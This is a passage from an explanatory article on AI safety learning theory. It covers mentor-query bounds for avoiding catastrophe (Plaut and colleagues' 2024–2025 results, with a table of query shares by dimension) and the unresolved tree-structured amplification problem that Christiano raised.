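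The positive result needs a limit on how complicated the mentor's policy can be. One such limit is that the set of possible policies has a finite *VC dimension*, the largest number of situations for which the set includes every combination of actions. For example, rules of the form "approve any route below some cost" have a VC dimension of 1, because no such rule approves the more expensive of two routes and rejects the cheaper one. This limit suffices only if the situations are also not too concentrated in a few places. If an opponent can choose the situations freely, Plaut and colleagues need a stricter condition.

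Their program follows an ordinary learning method but asks the mentor whenever the current situation is far from every earlier one in which the mentor took the action the program is about to take. It also asks occasionally at random. As T grows, the total extra risk of catastrophe and the share of steps on which the program asks both go to zero, but the share falls very slowly when a situation takes many numbers (dimensions) to describe.

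Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, improved the limit on questions and extended the result to settings where actions permanently change which situations come next. With n dimensions, the limit grows as T to the power (4n + 1)/(4n + 2) in the 2024 result and (2n + 1)/(2n + 2) in the 2025 one. For a million steps, leaving out constants and logarithms, this gives:

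| Dimensions | Share of steps with a question, 2024 limit | Share of steps with a question, 2025 limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 3% |
| 10 | 72% | 53% |
| 300 | 99% | 98% |

The word-labeling study used 300 dimensions for single words, and describing a whole question about transit would probably take more. The 2025 paper describes its limits as "only barely sublinear" when n is large. It suggests that starting with a set of existing examples could help a great deal, since the program would no longer have to ask the mentor about every kind of situation.

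The method also needs a reliable measure of distance. Adding "not" to a question barely changes the text but reverses the answer, so the measure must place the two versions far apart. Plaut and colleagues need only the distance to the nearest earlier situation, but they assume the program can calculate it perfectly.

In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) study a different problem, in which a program has no mentor but can either act or safely do nothing. The program acts only in situations close enough to familiar ones, and they prove that its average shortfall goes to zero when situations are drawn independently from a fixed distribution. In amplification, doing nothing would leave a subquestion unanswered, and the overseer or H' would have to work around the gap.

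*A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) studies a program that learns which expert answers are worth requesting while learning how to correct them. Its guarantee limits the total shortfall from both kinds of learning, but it assumes that the expected errors follow a linear formula. Because the limit applies only to the total, it doesn't rule out a single disastrous answer.

### What remains open for trees

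None of these results solves Christiano's tree-structured problem. They cover decisions that a program actually faces, one after another, whereas he wants an acceptable prediction for every question in the tree, even those that never come up.

A designer could accept a weaker guarantee that covers only the questions that come up in training. H' receives these questions one at a time, so the theorems about sequences could apply to it if their other assumptions held. The theorems would limit the errors of H' but not those of X, which learns from the results and may answer a question that H' has never worked through.

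Even this weaker goal requires very small errors at each step. In the discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Christiano considered how to keep the probability of catastrophe at most 1 + ε times what it would be with the human. He thought the number of human answers must grow at least in proportion to 1/ε, and that a tree of N predictions might need ε to be as small as 1/N. If each step in a tree of 2,047 questions can make a bad outcome 1% more likely than it would be with the human, the whole tree can make it 1.01²⁰⁴⁷, or about 700 million, times more likely, and the guarantee is worthless. With ε = 1/2,047, that factor stays below 2.72. But the number of human answers then grows with the size of the tree, so the prime-counting example would need at least on the order of 10³⁰.

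Christiano suggested that a predictor might avoid this by also considering what the human would have done elsewhere in the tree, but he hadn't worked out whether that was feasible. Nobody appears to have proved the tree-structured problem solvable or unsolvable. Christiano wrote that if it can't be solved, that would be a real challenge to building a capable system from predictions of human answers.
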